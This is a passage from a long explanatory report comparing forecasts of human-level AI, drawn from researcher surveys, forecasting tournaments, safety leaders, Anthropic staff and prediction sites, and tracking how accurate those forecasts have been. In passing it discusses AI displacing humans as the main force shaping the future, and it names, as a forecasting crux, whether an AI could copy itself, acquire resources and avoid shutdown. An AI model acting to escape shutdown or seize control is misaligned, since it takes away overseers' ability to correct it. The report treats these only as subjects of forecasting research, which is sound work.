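For 2050, the mean is (80 + 30 + 5) / 3, or about 38%, and the median is the middle answer, 30%. If Ana raised her answer from 80% to 100%, the mean would rise to 45% but the median would stay at 30%. For 2100, the mean is 70%, lower than the median of 90%. Chloe's lower answer pulls the mean down, but the median is high because the other two respondents think the milestone is very likely by then.

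Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations. The median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so using the median always makes the group look more certain about when the milestone will arrive. The mean gives weight to extreme views, while the median depends only on how many people are on each side of it, not on how extreme their views are.

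Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few answers of "never," which count as 100 million years, dominate the result. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Statisticians sometimes recommend the geometric mean of odds, which responds strongly to the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance. It fails here because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero would make the whole group's forecast zero.

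Averages of the FAOL forecasts hide a deep split among respondents. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The pooled 50% date of 2116 is therefore roughly when the mean of these two opposed groups reaches 50%, rather than a year many respondents agreed on. Because one group expects full automation extremely late or never, the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Opinions about HLMI also vary widely, but they don't split as sharply into two groups.

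Grace and colleagues' graphs can make it look as if respondents agreed, because a narrow band surrounds each pooled curve. That band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, and it is narrow mainly because so many people answered. With this many respondents, it would stay narrow even if they disagreed completely. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

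### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers to both. Because fewer people answered the FAOL question, he resampled their answers until the two wordings had equal weight. He then combined the curves by taking their median. In the combined forecast, full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

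He also reports how far respondents disagreed. The middle half gave full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%, with a quarter of respondents below that range and a quarter above it. For 2103, the middle half ranges from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the wording rather than real disagreement, since someone who was asked to name years for the automation of tasks would probably have given a lower probability if the software had assigned them the question about occupations and fixed years. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might say experts have no stable opinion on the matter.

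This makes the headline "50% by 2047" look much weaker. It answers only one of two similar questions, and pooling both while switching from the mean to the median lowers the probability for almost the same year to 20%. Averaging the original HLMI and FAOL curves equally but keeping the mean would give about 35% by 2050. The switch to the median accounts for the rest of the drop, and Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of answers, and moderately confident that they should pool the two wordings.

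His main argument for pooling is that most people will remember only one date, and readers given two can choose the one they prefer. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. He adds that Grace and colleagues already pool the two answer formats, despite the large difference between them, so they cannot object to pooling in principle.

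But equal weight is right only if both wordings measure the same thing equally well. That depends on what caused the gap, which the survey cannot show. If FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, their answers do not belong in a forecast of ability, and the HLMI curve is the better guide. If the examples made them think harder about difficult jobs, their answers deserve more weight than the HLMI answers, and the best estimate for full automation is later than 2073.

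### What the answers say about 2050 and 2100

Adamczewski's 20% and 80% dates fall almost exactly on the two years that dominate the wider debate, and he notes that readers can round them to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value. The estimates for those years differ by method as follows:

| Answers used | How combined | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | Just over 50% | Just under 80% |
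| FAOL only | Mean | Just under 20% | Just under 50% |
| Both equally | Mean | About 35% | Just under 65% |
| Both equally | Median | Just over 20% | Just under 80% |

In 2023, AI researchers as a group gave full automation at least about a one-in-five chance of being feasible by 2050, and at least a one-in-five chance of still not being feasible in 2100. The survey can't show whether they thought it more likely than not by 2050, because the answer changes with the wording. Their answers to the HLMI question imply "probably by 2050", while their answers to the FAOL question imply "probably not this century", so anyone who cites the survey for either claim is relying on one question alone.

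The survey is a better guide to changes in opinion, since a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Researchers clearly became more impressed by AI between 2022 and 2023. The 50% dates for both questions moved earlier, and the FAOL shift was also statistically significant among respondents who named years.

Neither date rules out AI being in control earlier, because a system that could outwit governments might still be unable to fix a roof. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the results objected that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or kill everyone, before anyone had observed HLMI or FAOL.

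## How do superforecasters, safety specialists, company staff and prediction sites compare?

Leaders in AI safety and employees of AI companies tend to expect faster progress than other groups. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, tend to expect slower progress. But the groups have rarely answered the same question in the same year, so some of the difference between their forecasts comes from wording and timing.

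### How the organizers collected the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and of developments that might lead to them. They discussed the questions in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments. The institute rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved others' forecasts. Participants made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

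Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue through 2028. Every month it sends new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Many of the questions are about measurable things, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, so the institute can check later who was right.

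Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. The site pools the forecasts, and the pooled forecast can change within days of relevant news. But users choose which questions to answer and can usually see what others have predicted.

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of catastrophic risk, polled upcoming attendees. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers.

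| Group | Collected | Event | People | Median answer (or share who agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | By October 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 27–32 | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Experts in the tournament | By October 2022 | Same | 12–15 | 3% by 2030, 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | "Weak" AGI; "strong" AGI | Open to anyone | 2028; 2040 |
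| Skeptics in the follow-up project | 2023 | AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 11 | 2450 |
| Worried experts in the follow-up project | 2023 | Same | 11 | 2045 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI's importance by 2040 | Over 300 | Comparable to electricity or the automobile |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 59 | 2033 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 1,334 | 91% agreed |
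| US adults | August 2026 | Same | 10,980, half of them asked about 2030 | 39% agreed |

### AGI by 2050 or by 2100

In the tournament's main question about AGI, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median superforecaster thought this unlikely by 2050 but likely by 2100, while the median expert thought it almost as likely as not by 2050. A straight line between each group's 2050 and 2100 answers reaches 50% at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. According to Hadshar, the two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, but most strongly on AI.

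These medians come from few people, since most participants did not answer the AGI question. Only five of the experts who did were AI specialists. Those five gave a 9% chance by 2030, three times the figure for the experts as a whole, but their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were almost the same as the other experts'.

The participants gave earlier dates when the institute replaced Bostrom's judgment with a list of tests. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game quickly. The median dates were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Both groups were very unsure, and the superforecasters' median 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

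A stricter definition had the opposite effect. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13% and the median expert 25%. Both figures are lower than the same groups gave for 2050 in the tournament, even though the deadline was twenty years later. The definition is the most likely reason, although more people answered this time and the institute offered no reward for accuracy.

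Experts gave inconsistent answers even when the definition was fixed. In the later survey, the institute defined transformative AI as world output in one year exceeding its previous record by more than 15%. The median expert gave this a 16% chance by 2070. Asked about the same growth without the words "transformative AI," the experts gave it only a 10% chance by 2100. An event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so the label seems to have raised the estimate.

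### When, or whether, AI displaces humans

In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up project to find out why the two camps disagreed. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

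Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain a difference this large. Hardly anyone moved toward the other side's view.

The participants also looked for near-term disagreements that might explain their disagreement about 2100, seeking questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants.

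The camps agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

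Forecasters have very rarely dated anything so close to AI running the world. The typical skeptic expected it to happen eventually, around 2450, so the dispute was in a sense about timing, though for anyone planning for this century that date amounts to "no." The skeptics also expected more than three centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work and AI becoming the main force in the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

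Eleven people chosen for their skepticism cannot represent superforecasters in general, but the much larger group in the tournament showed a similar pattern. They put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 75%, but the chance of a year with more than 15% economic growth by then at less than 3%. They evidently thought AGI could exist for a long time without transforming the economy.

### LEAP and the 23% that was not a probability

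LEAP's experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. These groups made similar forecasts. The institute compared them in pairs, question by question, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%); chance alone would produce about 5%. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but expected somewhat less progress where the two differed.

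This agreement contrasts with the 2022 tournament, but most LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040, and the follow-up project had already found that people can disagree about 2100 without disagreeing much about 2030. Only 20 of LEAP's industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides little evidence about whether employees of these leading companies forecast differently from everyone else.

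Individual experts disagree with each other far more than the groups do. For example, a quarter of the experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least 50% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter forecast 10% or less.

LEAP's members forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier inventions. The experts gave a 32% chance that it would at least equal a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. They gave a 15% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the videocassette recorder. The public expected a smaller impact, giving on average a 43% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity or the automobile, compared with 63% among the experts.

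The panel's most quoted result concerns three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer, finishes years of research in days or weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between them. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

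However, the panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose, in December 2030, each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out the error in November 2025, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail and discussed it with the institute.

Two imaginary forecasters, Dana and Elias, could both answer 23% and still disagree about whether the rapid scenario might win the vote. Dana is sure that most of the panel will choose "moderate" for 2030 and 23% will choose "rapid," which leaves the rapid scenario no chance of winning. Elias thinks there is a 23% chance that the world will have changed so much that the whole panel chooses "rapid," and that otherwise nobody will. The panel can choose only the closest of three scenarios, so even a unanimous vote for "rapid" would not mean that the whole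 description had come true. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

### AI safety leaders

The 59 safety leaders whose answers the organizers published gave much earlier dates than the tournament's participants. They estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. The latest answer was 2045, so all 59 thought there was at least a 50% chance by 2050. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

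Like the AI Impacts questions, this one asked about feasibility, not adoption. Several respondents said that including manual jobs had made their dates later, and one said their dates would be one to three years earlier for work done on a computer. That difference is small compared with the one among superforecasters, whose dates for AGI vary by decades depending on the definition. People who expect AI to speed up its own development tend to expect each milestone soon after the last, so the choice of milestone affects their forecasts less.

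The middle half of the leaders' dates fell between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Individual leaders may still have been unsure of their own dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. A poll of fifty people with forecasts that broad would still show a narrow range if their medians were all near 2033.

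The organizers also asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%, but respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another would not count deliberately handing power to AI successors that kept many human values. Both could expect AI to run the world by 2100 and still give a low answer.

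### Anthropic's staff and the public

Company staff see new systems early and use them heavily, but they have a stake in the company's success. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary in Korean, describes Anthropic's comparison of its staff with US adults. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults online and weighted their answers to match the population. Half the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults chose "don't know." Staff didn't have that option but could skip questions.

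US workers and Anthropic's staff had similar opinions of what AI could already do, but Anthropic's staff expected much more of it by 2030. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to cover 28% of their working time by then, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Sacher and colleagues report that more than half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

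Part of this difference comes from the kinds of jobs people hold, since Anthropic employs many programmers and few nurses or roofers. But the staff were also far more likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery, a question that isn't about the respondent's own job. The public may be moving toward the staff's view. When Morning Consult repeated its poll in September with 7,613 adults, the share who expected such a discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

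Experience with the technology is one plausible cause. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. People who work this way have already seen AI take over much of their job, so it is natural for them to expect more. They may also be generalizing from an unusually favorable case, a software company that has rebuilt its work around its own product.

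In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how the economy would respond.

### Metaculus and other forecasting groups

When the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weaker form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Those medians are now four years old, and the site's medians can change so fast that they mean little without a date. One team in the tournament noted that the median for weak AGI had moved six years closer during 2022.

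Skilled forecasters do not all give late dates for AGI. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. Samotsvety defined AGI by a Turing test against a highly capable person who could consult experts, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Neither the definition nor ChatGPT's release seems enough to explain the gap between 1% and 31% for 2030. The two groups' forecasts are much closer for 2100 than for 2030 or 2050.

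### Why the groups differ

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety or join a leading AI company, so both groups would give early dates even if they had learned nothing from their work. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2035 and half expect it after 2060. If 10% of the first half and 1% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 50 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 5 who expect it after 2060. A poll of these 55 would find that 91% expect AGI by 2035, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

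Invitations can add to this effect. One critic of the safety leaders' poll argued that the summit's guests came mostly from a single cluster of organizations and ideas, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The organizers accepted that the guests leaned toward that cluster. In the 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers, those at universities were more skeptical of explosive progress than those at companies, probably also partly because of selection.

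Agreement among safety leaders is weak evidence for their early dates, since the field would attract people who agreed whether or not the dates were right. The dates could still be right, and some people may have entered the field because they had examined the evidence more closely than their colleagues.

Forecasters also read and defer to one another, which causes a similar problem. Teams in the tournament cited Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra's model, Karnofsky's estimates and the AI Impacts surveys, and one team thought it might be wise "to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for longer. Karnofsky had relied partly on Cotra's model, so a reader who finds Cotra, Karnofsky and a tournament team in rough agreement may be counting the same evidence three times.

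Perhaps the deepest disagreement is about which evidence to trust. Some forecasters start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. They point out that people have predicted human-level AI for some 75 years and that economies rarely change quickly. Others extend recent trends in computing power and performance. One team in the tournament wrote that this choice of evidence was the main difference between members who forecast early dates and those who forecast late ones. Some of the members with late dates also thought that larger models would not be enough without a new scientific breakthrough, so they saw no reason to extend the trend to AGI.

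The two approaches may suit different parts of the question. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the most successful AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking trends in AI's abilities seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. According to Nardo, the course of AI now depends more on politics, the economy and culture, where the same people have predicted less well and extending a trend can give the wrong answer. If Nardo is right, the worried experts' success in predicting AI's abilities lends little support to their date of 2045 for AI displacing humans. Base rates do not clearly support the skeptics' date of 2450 either, because no society has yet had to decide how much power to leave to machines that outperform it.

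## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but many shorter-range ones can. Before about 2010, people who publicly predicted human-level AI often expected it too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. Their predictions about its social effects have a mixed record.

### Early predictions

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would pass his test 30% of the time, but they had not done so by then. A 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade also did not come true on time.

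Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 such dates, which colleagues had collected from publications going back to 1950. About a third (34) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One popular explanation is that a date 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

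Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The cluster is therefore real but much weaker among AI researchers outside AGI.

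Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had looked about as far ahead as the others. This similarity is weak evidence against the later predictions, because a prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead. Published predictions also come from people who chose to make them. Most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 survey expected human-level AI to take at least 50 years, so they were not too optimistic.

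Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback has held up better. Experts tend to become accurate when they soon learn whether they were right, but people who predict the arrival of human-level AI get no such feedback. So far, only the earliest dates in the survey forecasts have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by those dates, as both groups had thought most likely.

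### Forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. Participants had forecast the best AI scores on three standard tests, and the year in which AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

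| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-changing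 quantities.

People who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers for forecasts about the end of 2025, and 421 people took part, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They were somewhat too optimistic about a test of practical programming (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

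LEAP's panelists mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared the panel's forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). One question was about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

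| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
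| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical panelist was further off. His time horizon forecast of 6 hours was closer.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed that it would partly return to its earlier pace. He had also misinterpreted low benchmark scores. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores can still be low shortly before they climb steeply.

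### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest error was about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 respondents' pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a problem of this kind by 2050. The respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

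AI reached the milestone less than two years later. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but Todd wrote in October that it still awaited formal validation. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the communities behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, verified the result. The 2023 respondents had also given 2045 as the date for AI to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

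Forecasters with more recent information did not expect the breakthrough either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The panel's other groups gave similar answers. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

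Question wording explains a small part of these errors. The 17 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, but that question requires AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude for part of the work, so the Riemann proof might not count even after publication. LEAP's question, however, also counted cases in which AI only helped.

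A single early success does not prove that a median was wrong. A researcher who gave 2054 as the 50% date might also have given a 10% chance by 2030, and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the tournament's participants also underestimated AI on the Olympiad and all three standard tests, and most of LEAP's panelists underestimated it on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

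In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem when nobody could predict when it would be solved. They distinguished progress through steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they predict badly. Todd had assumed that AI might master hard problems with known answers well before it could have original ideas, but it began having original ideas within months of mastering those problems. Forecasts that assume AGI won't arrive until someone has a new scientific insight face the same difficulty, because the insight could come next year or in forty years.

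### Predictions that were too fast

Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that company heads expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. This ranking depends partly on his judgment, since the panel answered fixed questions while company heads made looser public statements.

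The company heads look much worse when their predictions are counted as right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions and uses AI models to check the verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and judged four of them wrong. Three of the wrong predictions were by company heads and were about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the one correct prediction, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

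The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its success rate of one in five does not apply to AI predictions in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Company heads could therefore have a poor record on the site and still be roughly right about the pace of progress.

The fourth miss shows how hard such grading can be. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. The site marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. His advice about training was clearly bad, but those figures measure employment, while his five-year prediction was about how well AI would read scans.

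### Money, jobs and public opinion

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and it has not had one. They deserve only modest credit, because large economies seldom change much within 18 months and a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have made the same prediction.

Revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected. AI Digest's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, yet their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions about AI's social effects, whereas most of their errors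 about its abilities have been in the same direction.

### From short-range questions to 2050

A reader who trusted the tournament's superforecasters and experts equally in 2022 should now favor the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and gave the three test scores between 2.2 and 3.5 times. These factors multiply to about 65, but odds of 65 to 1 would be justified only if the four results were independent. All four largely reflect unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four.

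Superforecasters gave a median 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 33%, and weighting experts 3 to 1 gives 39%. Both groups predicted slower AI progress than occurred, which is some reason to go higher still. But the calculation depends on people who are good at predicting test scores a few years ahead also being good at predicting AGI decades ahead.

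The available evidence gives little support to that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the major risks by 2100. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. Epoch AI points out that someone who expects rapid benchmark gains can still give a late date for HLMI if they think benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close it is. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for dates several decades away, and benchmark results alone cannot settle his disagreement with Lifland.

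Forecasts by AI systems have the same limitation, since they have been tested in contests whose questions can be settled fairly soon. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had likely caught up by the summer of 2026, so Cowen was much closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a separate contest, in which professional forecasters finished ahead of AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that researchers still need to learn how the success of AI systems declines on less traditional questions.

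Forecasters' errors about AI's abilities may not carry over to their forecasts of social change, because the two depend on different people. A few companies can raise a test score by spending more on research and computing, but many managers, regulators and voters would have to accept AI before it could take over decisions in hospitals or ministries. Forecasters overestimated the use of machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, another technology that depended on large investments outside the laboratory. The median superforecaster expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

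Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI. Nobody can test a national budget or a peace treaty this way before it takes effect. The mathematics results are therefore a good reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts of AI running the world earlier by the same amount.

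Customers began paying for AI on a large scale sooner than even optimists expected, which is a reason not to assume that social change will always be slow. They might also come to rely on AI sooner than expected. But none of the forecasting questions settled so far were about whether AI had taken over decisions from people, so this record doesn't show when, or whether, AI will displace humans as the main force in the world.

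## How do models turn trends into arrival dates?

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of estimating it directly. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what level would be enough for the AI they have in mind, and work out when the trend will reach that level. Other people can check each step and see how changing an assumption moves the date. But the forecaster still has to judge what level is enough, and that judgment can move the date by decades.

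### Biological anchors

For several years the best-known calculation was Ajeya Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020) released the result that September in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that it might contain errors. She measured everything in compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

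She began by estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she made comparisons with biology. Suppose a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave each of these "anchors" a weight:

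| Anchor | Compute needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain uses from birth to adulthood | 5% |
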